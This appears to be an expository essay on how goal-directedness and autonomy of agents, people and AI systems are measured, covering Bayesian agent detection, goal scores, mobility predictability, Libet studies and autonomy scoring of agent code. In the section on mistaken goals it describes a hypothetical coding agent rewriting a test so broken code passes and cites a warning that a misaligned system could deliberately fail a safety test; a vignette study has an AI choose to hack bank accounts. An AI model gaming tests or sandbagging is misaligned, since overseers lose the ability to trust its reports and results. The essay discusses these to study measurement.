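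Vingean uncertainty comes from the length of an agent's computation, not from randomness. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* suggested that someone could in principle predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper, though not during a game. The uncertainty shrinks in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where an adult who knows the best replies has little to learn from a perfect opponent.

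### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of forecasting the intentional stance. The forecaster treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what it should do given those beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up, and the design stance, which uses knowledge of how the system was designed to work. On his view, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it.

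*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat the room if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, represented by a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and useful. The network can play well without searching through future moves, so even a system that only reacts to the present position can be easier to predict from its goal than from its mechanism.

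### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two families of explanation for its path:

- A *device* chooses its next move from what is directly in front of it and the move it has just made. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so the family contains 4²⁴ fixed rules, some of which follow walls or go in circles.
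- An *agent* heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error.

Each family gives a probability to every move in the path, averaged over its members. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole path. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path})}{P(\text{device} \mid \text{path})} = \frac{P(\text{path} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{path} \mid \text{device})}$$

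The path's surprise is easier to compare in bits. Each extra bit under one family doubles the odds in favour of the other. The table gives the published results, converted to bits.

| Path | Surprise for a device | Surprise for an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Along the walls | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
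| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device |

The straight path to the magenta balloon favours an agent over a device as the explanation by about 10 bits, or odds of nearly 1,000 to 1. An inefficient agent can still be recognised, since the slow trip to the blue balloon was also much harder to explain as the behaviour of a device than as that of an agent.

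The path that changed direction was classified as an agent's only because the researchers let agents switch goals. When they allowed only one goal, the surprise for an agent rose from 44 bits to 133, above the 93 for a device. So an observer who doesn't consider that an agent might switch goals could mistake it for a machine that follows simple rules.

On the random path, both families did slightly worse than blind guessing, which gives exactly 200 bits of surprise over 100 moves with four equally likely options each. The method still gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, because it compared only two explanations.

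### Scoring a goal in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how much a goal improves predictions of an agent's behavior, compared with a forecast that treats all the agent's options as equally likely.

A goal alone doesn't give a forecast, because the observer also needs to know how good the agent is at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a range of forecasts, from an agent that acts at random to one that never makes a mistake. At each level of success, they choose the forecast with the highest entropy, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level. They then keep whichever forecast fits the agent best. For a single decision with *n* options, the score in bits is

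$$G = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a \mid s)] - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the agent takes, and *π_β* is the forecast probability of that action. The number *β* sets how much more probability the forecast gives to actions that better serve the goal. At *β* = 0 every action is equally likely, and as *β* grows the probability concentrates on the best one.

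In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares and sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability. It can go either way, so a uniform guess has 1 bit of surprise. The score depends on how often the mouse goes towards the cheese:

| How often it picks the rewarded action | Average surprise using the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 |
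| 100% | 0 bits | 1 |

For the middle row, the best forecast gives the rewarded action a probability of 80%. Its average surprise is the entropy of an 80–20 choice, 0.72 bits, so the score is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The score is much lower than the success rate because choosing at random would already succeed half the time.

A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 1, with a negative *β*. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such perfect failure is unlikely to be an accident, although they mention that the score could be given a minus sign. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. Ten choices among four options each allow a score of up to 20 bits, so raw scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

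This score can be at the opposite extreme from *A*, the measure of self-determination. A mouse that always follows the cheese has a goal score of 1 but an *A* of 0, because the cheese's position determines every move. A mouse that alternated between left and right regardless of the cheese would have an *A* of 1 and, if the cheese were placed at random, a goal score of 0.

### The stuck switch

A switch stuck on the left would also score 1 if the cheese were always on the left, because it would pick the rewarded action every time. The simplest remedy is to vary the situation. If the cheese is on each side half the time, the switch is right only half the time and its score falls to 0, while the mouse still scores 1. The variation has to be thorough, because the switch still scores 0.53 if the cheese is on the left in 90% of trials.

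Even thorough variation fails if the observer considers other goals. The goal of ending up on the left predicts the switch perfectly wherever the cheese is, and restores its score to 1. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that, given a wide enough choice of goals, any agent that always responds to a situation in the same way is maximally directed towards its own actions. They say that measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. They prefer to consider only goals about other things, such as the state of the world afterwards. That helps, but it doesn't rule out the goal of ending up on the left, which is also a state of the world.

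*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a better test for such cases. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

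Their own mouse stands on ice. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time. Choosing left now gives the better chance, 0.70, and a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left after enough trials to learn this. The stuck switch fails the same test. If pushing left began to move things right, a system that aimed to end up on the left would start pushing right, but the switch would stay where it was.

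By this test, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if someone converted the heater into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to programs trained by trial and error. The finished program generally can't adapt once training has ended, so they count the training process as the agent. This is inconvenient for assessing a single finished product, but it correctly identifies the source of much of a simple system's apparent purpose. A coding agent might pass the test without retraining. If its instructions said that the command for running tests now deleted the files, it could read this and stop using the command.

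MacDermott and colleagues object that this test gives only a yes-or-no answer and is hard to apply in practice. Their own score measures degrees, but only for situations where someone has observed the agent. They suggest combining the two by calculating the score after changing how the environment works, which would be a sensible way to expose the stuck switch.

### One behaviour, many goals

A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that there is no general way to tell such goals apart. Every goal has more specific versions. For example, a player trying to win a tennis match may be trying to win it by a certain margin. And a goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour, as Abel and colleagues note.

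The scoring method handles that last case well. If an agent doesn't care what happens, the forecast from its goal gives every action the same probability, so the goal scores 0. A goal has to rule out some behaviour as well as fit what the agent does. Experiments can separate some of the other cases. A tester can offer the mouse bread to see whether it wants cheese in particular, or move the cheese to see whether it only likes that corner. In theory, an experimenter who can design the agent's environments can identify its goal. But the proof assumes that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out, and language-model agents are unlikely to do either.

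Some pairs of goals can't be told apart in normal operation. Suppose a coding agent can affect a company's customers only through the software it releases. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in such a case the agent will seem at least as directed towards the intermediate step (the software) as towards the final one (the customers). This helps a forecaster who can't wait to see the final result, but it also means that an observer can't tell from the agent's work whether it cares about the customers or only about the software.

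The score also depends on which goals the observer tries. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. They made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four, and scored an optimal agent each time. When they used the true goal, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of purpose when more ways of behaving succeed. When they instead used a neural network to search for a goal that fitted the agent's behavior, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the true one.

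The gap was larger for an agent that made a random move 10% of the time. It scored 2.4 on the true goal and 26.1 on the goal the network found. A low score may therefore mean that the agent has no goal or that the observer has tried the wrong ones. MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating the score as a measure of how much evidence a chosen set of variables provides that the agent has a goal.

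### Relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to choose a frame of reference to judge whether a system has agency. This frame includes the system's boundary, how to decide whether the system causes its own actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting.

Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C. An observer can credit it with the goal of keeping the room at 20°C, and needs some further principle to rule this out. Whether a system adapts also depends on the observer's definition. A program that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if its response to a given input must change. Even the test of changing what actions do depends on the frame, because someone must first draw a diagram of causes and effects. MacDermott and colleagues show that essentially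 the same example of a mouse and cheese can be drawn in two ways, and that the method of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in only one of the drawings.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and haven't yet given a formal proof. They argue persuasively that an observer has to make these choices, but less persuasively that the choices are arbitrary, since they themselves suggest one way to choose, by preferring frames that predict or explain more. By that standard, attributing a goal to the broken thermostat is useless, because "it always sets 20°C" gives the same forecasts.

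Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores measure only how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system, though they accept that the scores may be useful in practice. A good fit is enough for forecasting, but not for knowing what an agent will pursue in situations that nobody has tested.

### Goals in language-model agents

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by measuring how fully models use their relevant capabilities to pursue a given goal. They estimated a model's capabilities in controlled settings, calculated the best performance those capabilities would allow, and compared it with the model's actual performance. Suppose an agent can find 90% of bugs when that is its only task,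 and can fix 90% of the bugs that someone points out. It should be able to find and fix about 81% when it has to do both, so a result of 50% would suggest that it isn't fully using its capabilities.

This measure captures something closer to motivation than to predictability. Everitt and colleagues compare it to tests of human persistence, such as how long people keep working on anagrams that may have no solution. An agent that reliably gave up after one attempt would score badly on their measure but be very easy to predict.

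Arghal and colleagues studied an agent's actions directly by having GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move step by step through grids to a goal square, with the whole grid in view. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each grid. In larger grids with more walls, it took the best step less often and its choices had more entropy. The same agent with the same goal was therefore less predictable on harder tasks. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

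They measured entropy by counting what the model did across runs, rather than by reading the probability it gave to each action. Once the model had written out its reasoning, it gave one action a probability of nearly 1, so measuring uncertainty only at that point would miss the variation in the reasoning that came before.

A second set of grids contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong steps went towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

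An observer who knew only the assigned goal would have predicted the result on the grid without the door almost perfectly, but wouldn't have expected the detours. The model may have headed for the key because keys usually matter in games, or because it misunderstood what the key was for. We can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

Looking inside the model might help. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's planned steps. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from the networks' internal settings which task each had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. The results don't conflict, because reading the current activity of one network is much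 easier than finding a common sign of a goal across many separately trained ones. But a map that includes the goal square shows only that the model has registered where the goal is, not that it is pursuing the goal.

### When the observer has the wrong goal

A forecast based on an agent's goal can fail badly if the forecaster is wrong about the goal. Suppose a developer believes that her coding agent aims to fix bugs, but training has led it to aim for passing tests. For easy bugs, both goals lead to the same result, because repairing the code is the simplest way to pass. After hundreds of successes, she gives the agent a 99% chance of fixing the next bug. Then the agent meets a bug it can't repair and rewrites the test so that the faulty code passes. She had given that failure a probability of 1%, which corresponds to 6.6 bits of surprise.

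More successes with easy bugs wouldn't have warned her, since an agent with either goal was equally likely to fix them. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and others of strict limits on what anyone can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour, particularly when conditions change or the agent is mistaken about its surroundings. They also warn that a system with the wrong goal could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if doing so served that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard give a simple example of two mice competing for cheese. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

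Mistaking an agent's goal has worse consequences when the agent is more capable. A weak agent with the wrong goal might fail to pass the test by any method, but a strong one will find a method that works. Greater capability therefore makes results easier to predict only if the observer has identified the goal correctly. Otherwise, her predictions will be wrong more consistently.

An agent that becomes more capable can therefore move in both directions on the continuum from predictable to autonomous. A less capable observer finds its individual actions harder to foresee, but finds its results easier to foresee if she knows its goal. Neither change shows that the agent has become more independent of people, since a developer may approve every step of a highly capable agent. Predicting an agent's actions is also sometimes more useful than predicting its results. The developer had no warning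 from knowing her agent's goal, but if she had known that it almost never edits test files, she could have stopped it when it opened one.

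## How predictable are people, and do they mistake randomness for freedom?

A developer can sometimes predict her coding agent's actions better from its habits than from its goal. Researchers have also tried to calculate how predictable habit makes people, using phone companies' billing records. Each record shows which mast handled a call, and so roughly where the customer was.

In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) studied three months of mobile phone records for 50,000 people. They concluded that even the best possible method, using only a person's past locations, could correctly predict their location in the next hour at most about 93% of the time.

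### From entropy to a limit

A typical person in the records visited about 64 places. If they chose among these at random each hour, their location would have about 6 bits of entropy. But people spend most of their time in a few places and visit them in a regular order. When Song and colleagues took this into account, the typical entropy fell to 0.8 bits, equivalent to a random choice between fewer than two places.

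They turned this entropy into an accuracy with a result called Fano's inequality. Suppose a forecaster names the right one of *N* places with probability *P*. Anyone who has the forecast still needs to learn whether it is right, which takes at most *H(P)* bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *P*. If the forecast is wrong, they also need to learn which of the other *N* − 1 places the person is in, which takes at most log₂(*N* − 1) bits. The person's entropy, *S*, can't be greater than the average of what is left to learn, so the highest possible accuracy is the value of *P* that satisfies

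$$S = H(P) + (1-P)\log_2(N-1)$$

With *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 64, *P* is about 0.93, so the forecaster is wrong about 7% of the time. The two terms on the right are about 0.37 and 0.42 bits.

The limit varied little from person to person. It was at least 80% for everyone, and people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were about as predictable as people who stayed within about ten. The order and timing of visits mattered a great deal. Limits calculated only from how often each person visited each place varied widely and were most often around 30%.

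### A limit nobody had reached

Song and colleagues didn't forecast where anyone would go, and they described doing so as beyond their goals. But a news story that KDnuggets reposted as *Barabasi* (2010) claimed that Albert-László Barabási, one of the four researchers, could predict anyone's location at any time with an average accuracy of 93%. The headline of Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) went further, presenting a limit on how accurately locations can be forecast as a fact about behaviour in general.

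The closest the original paper came to a real forecast was a simple rule that guessed a person would be wherever they were most often found at that hour of the week. The rule was right about 70% of the time. It did best at night, at about 90%, and worst around lunch and the journey home. The researchers appear to have tested it on the same three months of data they used to derive it, so it may be less accurate in a new week.

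Much of the high limit comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, analysed phone location data from 604 people, mostly students in Denmark. They compared two tasks:

| What the forecaster has to name | Accuracy of a simple rule | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Location in the next hour | 88.3% | 95.5% |
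| Next place the person moves to | 39.8% | 71.1% |

The simple rule for predicting where a person would be in the next hour was to guess that they wouldn't move. The rule for predicting the next place they would go was to guess the one that most often followed their current location. Ikanovic and Mollgaard suggest that the limit on predictability in the first task approaches 100% as the interval gets shorter, since hardly anyone changes location within a minute. A figure for how predictable people are can therefore be brought close to 100% by choosing a short enough interval.

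Visits to new places also make people harder to predict. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) found that 20–25% of moves were to places the person hadn't visited before, and that people visited about 70% of locations only once. A forecaster who can only choose from a person's past locations will get every move to a new place wrong.

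### Forecasters who beat the limit

The limit also depends on a good estimate of entropy. The usual method comes from data compression. From each hour of the record, it finds the shortest run of locations that hasn't occurred earlier. Someone with a strict routine repeats long stretches of their week, so it takes a long run to find something new. The estimate is

$$\hat{H} = \frac{\log_2 n}{\bar{\Lambda}}$$

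where *n* is the number of hours and *Λ̄* is the average length of these runs. In a complete 90-day record, *n* is 2,160, and an average run of 14 hours would give 0.79 bits. (Real phone records are far from complete. A typical user's location was unknown for about 70% of the hours, so Song and colleagues had to extrapolate.)

Some forecasts of people's movements have been more accurate than the calculated limit, so it can't be a true limit. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, a study of 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire, put the limit at 88%. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple model in that study averaged 91% accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested neural networks with a memory of earlier movements on records from Lyon, the Lake Geneva area and Beijing.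 The networks significantly exceeded the calculated limits on the records that covered long periods.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the compression method overestimates entropy because it misses connections between movements that are far apart in time. For example, a method that looks for repeated runs could easily miss that someone visits her mother on the first Sunday of every month if she does different things in the weeks between. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) also calls the resulting limit erroneous, because the estimate approaches the true entropy very slowly. But the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) still credits the phone study with demonstrating that the predictability of human movement can reach 93%.

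### Predictable by choice

Even a correct limit on predictability wouldn't measure autonomy. A prisoner and a novelist who works at home might each spend nearly every hour in one place, and both would have limits close to 100%, but only the novelist chose to stay in and is free to leave. A courier might have a very low limit because a dispatcher keeps sending her to new addresses, although she doesn't choose any of them.

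Most people's routines combine choice and constraint. Someone may choose a job, but the employer sets the hours. Song and colleagues found no significant change in people's regularity at weekends, which they took as a sign that work schedules don't impose it. This is some evidence that people keep to routines by choice, but it isn't strong, because phone records can't show whether someone who visits the same café every Saturday likes it or has no other nearby. Cuttone and colleagues mention a study of Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, where the estimated limit of predictability was still as high as 85%, although many people presumably had little choice about where to go.

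Song and colleagues also point out that a person's activity can easily look random to someone who doesn't know their motives or schedule. Similarly, a robot's stop to recharge can surprise a visitor who can't see its battery level.

### A brain signal before the decision

Unlike a phone record, which shows only past behavior, a brain recording might reveal a choice before the person knows they have made it. Benjamin Libet and colleagues seemed to find this in 1983. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) describes the procedure. Participants watched a clock and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they liked, without planning the moment. They then reported when they had first wanted to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that begins up to a second or more before a voluntary movement.

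On average, the readiness potential began about 335 milliseconds before the reported intention, which came about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary action unconsciously, though he thought the last 200 milliseconds might leave time to consciously veto it. Other writers took the result as evidence that free will is an illusion.

The original analysis included only five people. Braun and colleagues combined 43 studies published between 1983 and 2019, with 804 participants, and found the same order of events. Brain activity began an average of 479 milliseconds before the reported intention (95% confidence interval 344 to 614). But only six of the studies, with 53 participants, measured that gap, and they found only one full replication of Libet's experiment. The brain activity probably does come first, but the evidence is thin for a finding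 that has so strongly influenced debates about free will.

Even a well-established gap wouldn't show that the signal predicts a movement. Researchers usually find the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the seconds before it. They don't normally check how often the same voltage change occurs when no movement follows. Braun and colleagues cite one study that found readiness potentials without a movement after them, and another in which about a third of voluntary button presses followed a voltage change in the opposite direction.

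*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) describes an explanation that Schurger and colleagues offered in 2012. When nothing else determines the moment to move, random fluctuations in brain activity build up until they happen to cross a threshold, and the person moves. Averaging the activity before many such crossings produces a smooth ramp that looks like preparation.

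For example, suppose a program adds 1 for every head and subtracts 1 for every tail, and presses a button when the total reaches 10. If you line up the recordings at the moment of the press, the total always ends with a climb to 10. But an observer who sees a total of 5 can't tell that a press is coming, because the total is equally likely to reach 0 or 10 first. In this model, noise largely determines the exact time of the movement, and the start of the ramp isn't a decision.

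### Choosing a charity

Nobody has a reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than another, so the experiment might reveal little about choices that people care about. Maoz and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice. They showed 18 participants pairs of non-profit organisations and asked them to choose one from each pair by pressing a key. In some blocks of trials, the choice determined which organisation would receive a $1,000 donation. In the others, each organisation would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed.

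| | Choice determined who got $1,000 | Both got $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the participant's earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| Average time to choose | 2.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Participants whose recordings showed a significant ramp | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The readiness potential was clear before arbitrary choices, but the researchers describe it as "strikingly absent" before deliberate ones. "Absent or much weaker" would be safer, and they use similar wording later in the paper. Their first test for a complete absence was inconclusive, but tests that used a different baseline, or the slope of the signal, gave better evidence. The difference remained when they compared each participant's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, so extra thinking time probably doesn't fully explain it.

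This is a good reason not to treat the readiness potential as a general sign that the brain has already decided. It doesn't show that the deliberate choices began consciously, though, because other brain activity could have preceded them.

For an observer who knew how participants had rated the organisations, a deliberate choice had about 0.44 bits of entropy and an arbitrary one had almost exactly 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. When participants strongly preferred one organisation and the money depended on their choice, they followed their ratings 99% of the time. They were therefore easiest to predict when they were acting on their own values, like the accountant who always refuses to sign false accounts, and hardest to predict when nothing depended on the choice.

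### Feeling free while following orders

Philosophers who make the luck objection argue that chance takes a choice out of a person's control, but people's sense of freedom seems to work differently. Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, asked 249 people from Harvard's study pool to do a simple online task. A P or a Q appeared on the screen 100 times, and each time participants pressed the matching key. For one group the letters alternated, and for the other the computer picked each letter at random.

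Afterwards, participants rated how freely they had chosen the keys, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.41 with alternating letters and 3.81 with random ones, although the computer had told both groups what to press every time. Their general beliefs about free will made no difference. Half the participants also saw a preview of each action, such as "I'll press P", to even out how much they thought about it beforehand, but this didn't significantly change the effect.

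Two further experiments, with people from the Mechanical Turk website, tested how free others seem. Participants watched a small triangle and imagined it was an alien on another planet. It moved forward, turned left or right, or rested, in seven sequences of nine actions. The predictable alien repeated one sequence seven times, while the random alien did the same mixture of actions in a newly shuffled order each time. In the last experiment, participants also learned that the aliens travelled only on flat ground, and saw a white path covering everywhere the alien would go.

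| Experiment | People analysed | Rating for predictable actions | Rating for random actions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own key presses | 214 | 3.41 | 3.81 | 5% |
| Alien on open ground | 271 | 2.76 | 3.36 | 11% |
| Alien on a visible path | 91 | 2.67 | 3.26 | 13% |

The last column (partial eta squared) is roughly the share of the variation in people's ratings explained by whether the sequence was random. Ebert and Wegner call these effects modest. Even the random aliens scored only slightly above the middle of the scale, so randomness made them seem freer but not fully free.

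When the path was visible, participants also rated the random alien as more conscious, more thoughtful, more human and more likely to have a soul. They didn't rate it as significantly more intelligent or competent. They also didn't hold it more responsible for any harm it might do, although participants in the open-ground experiment did.

Not all of this is as clearly a mistake as the paper's title implies. Participants in the open-ground experiment could not know what caused the alien's movements, and Ebert and Wegner accept that crediting the random alien with more freedom wasn't necessarily wrong. They added the path to make the environment's influence obvious. But the path showed only where the alien would go, so a participant could reasonably think that it was still choosing when to turn and when to rest.

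The key-press experiment is better evidence of a mistake, since everyone knew that the prompts dictated the keys. But the groups differed most clearly on whether they could have pressed another key and whether each press was the unavoidable result of earlier events. Those answers may not be mistakes, because participants could have disobeyed and random prompts don't follow from the ones before. The groups differed less on whether they felt they were choosing freely, and when the researchers analysed the conditions with and without the preview separately, that difference wasn't significant in either.

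The same pattern appeared in three samples and two quite different tasks, which makes a fluke less likely, although the same two researchers ran all three experiments. They think a random action seems free only if it also makes sense in its context. Someone who chooses at random between two good restaurants may seem free, but someone who orders a chair for dinner probably won't. The researchers also expect that fully determined behaviour can look free if it is complicated enough, which would apply to much ordinary software.

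### Crediting machines with minds

People seem to react similarly to unpredictable machines. In *Making sense by making sentient* (2010), Adam Waytz and colleagues reported that people were more inclined to attribute minds to devices that behaved unpredictably. For example, many people have said that a faulty printer has a mind of its own, even though a fault such as a loose cable gives it no more control over what it prints.

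Researchers have also tested how people respond when told outright how autonomous an AI system is. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. About 160 people each read one of three versions, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user had caused the loss.

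| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The study didn't vary how random the AI was, so it can't show whether people mistake randomness for autonomy. It does show that people consider who chose an action when they have that information. But their judgments were coarse. The AI that set its own goal was much more independent than the one that only chose its means, yet their causal ratings didn't differ significantly.

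The user's wrongdoing may also explain some of the change between the top two rows. A user who orders a hack has done something wrong, whereas a user who asks for money hasn't, so the versions differ in more than the AI's autonomy. Participants also thought the AI had foreseen the loss better when it chose to hack than when the user ordered it to, although the hack was the same.

In further experiments by Carro and Lagnado, the ratings depended on who acted and how the story described them. When a human did the hacking on an AI's detailed instructions, participants rated the human at about 84 as a cause, compared with 62.2 for an AI in the same role. In another experiment, participants read a description of the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description lowered the user's rating from 50.9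 to 25.0, although the instruction was the same.

### Autonomy ratings by human observers

These results are a problem for any measure that asks people to watch an agent and rate its autonomy. Suppose two coding agents have the same model, tools and permissions, but a developer has turned up the randomness in one agent's choice of words. That agent opens files in a different order each time and sometimes tries an unusual fix. Observers may well give it a higher score, even though it is no more independent of people. They could also underrate an agent that works alone for weeks but always follows the same steps. The effect may differ in size from the one found with the triangles, since coding agents give observers much more to judge.

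Asking raters about specific facts, such as whether a person approved a command or who chose the goal, would reduce the problem because they can check the answers in a log. If asked how autonomous an agent seems, they are more likely to rely on an impression. Raters should also see the same kind of description for every agent, because dividing a system into parts can by itself change the ratings. The same precautions are needed when the rater is a language model, since it may have learned people's habits of judgment from their writing.

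A designer can also test a rating scale before using it by having raters score two dummy agents with the same permissions. One picks at random from a short list of sensible actions, and the other works through the same list in a fixed order. If raters score the random agent higher for independence from people, the scale is partly measuring randomness.

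## How is the autonomy of software agents measured in code and in use?

Evaluators can measure a software agent's autonomy from its code and logs instead of relying on impressions. The code shows when the agent has to stop and ask a person, and the logs show how long it worked and who interrupted it. The two measures can differ because an agent might not do everything its code allows it to do alone.

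### Reading the code

An agent built on a language model also needs ordinary software to pass text between the model, its tools and the user. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, proposed scoring this "orchestration code" without running the agent. Reading code is cheaper than a test run and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework in which several agents can send one another messages.

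They define autonomy as the ability to implement decisions without human oversight, and score five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, concern the impact an agent could have, and the other three concern oversight. The last column shows their scores for Dream Team, an application for development work with quality assurance.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Dream Team |
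|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code | Higher |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer | Middle |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed way | Flexible, with a limit on the number of exchanges | No limit | Middle |
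| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | Higher |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | Lower |

Most of the scores depend on settings in the code. AutoGen's setting for the human in the loop can be "always", "terminate" or "never". To score the environment, the raters check whether the agent's code runs inside a Docker container, a closed-off area that protects the rest of the computer.

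Even a setting this explicit can be hard to score. Cihon and colleagues describe both Dream Team and a GraphRAG application, which reasons over data, as having one agent that requires human input, while the agents that carry out the work do not. Their scoring rules put such a mixture in the middle, yet Dream Team has the highest autonomy score for this attribute and the GraphRAG application has the lowest. Details of the code may justify the difference, but it shows how much the score depends on which agent the rater treats as the important one. The value "always" doesn't guarantee human control, since a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay.

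Three researchers scored ten applications: the five most popular projects that used AutoGen and five that the team chose for their significance. The raters' agreement was 0.64 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for orchestration (0.67) and the human in the loop (0.65). It was lowest for actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools or a second framework. With so few applications, the pilot shows that people can apply the method, but not that the resulting scores are correct.

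It found that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight and protected environments (containers), so whoever chooses those defaults strongly influences how independent the finished agents are. Composio was an exception, because its code consistently overrode the default and ran outside the container.

Some of the five scores measure things other than independence from people. An agent that gains the ability to run code scores higher even if a person still approves every command, just as a drone can move up the ALFUS scale by getting a harder mission. The orchestration score comes closest to measuring predictability, but raters base it on the setting for the maximum number of exchanges. Two agents that take turns in a fixed order for twenty rounds would get the middle score, even though anyone could predict which one writes next.

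### Judging from behaviour alone

A soldier who encounters an unfamiliar drone can't inspect its code and may not know its mission. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposed estimating a machine's level of autonomy by comparing its actions with a table of what people do in the same situation:

$$L \equiv \epsilon\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} H_a,\ \sum_{t=0}^{T} O_a\right)$$

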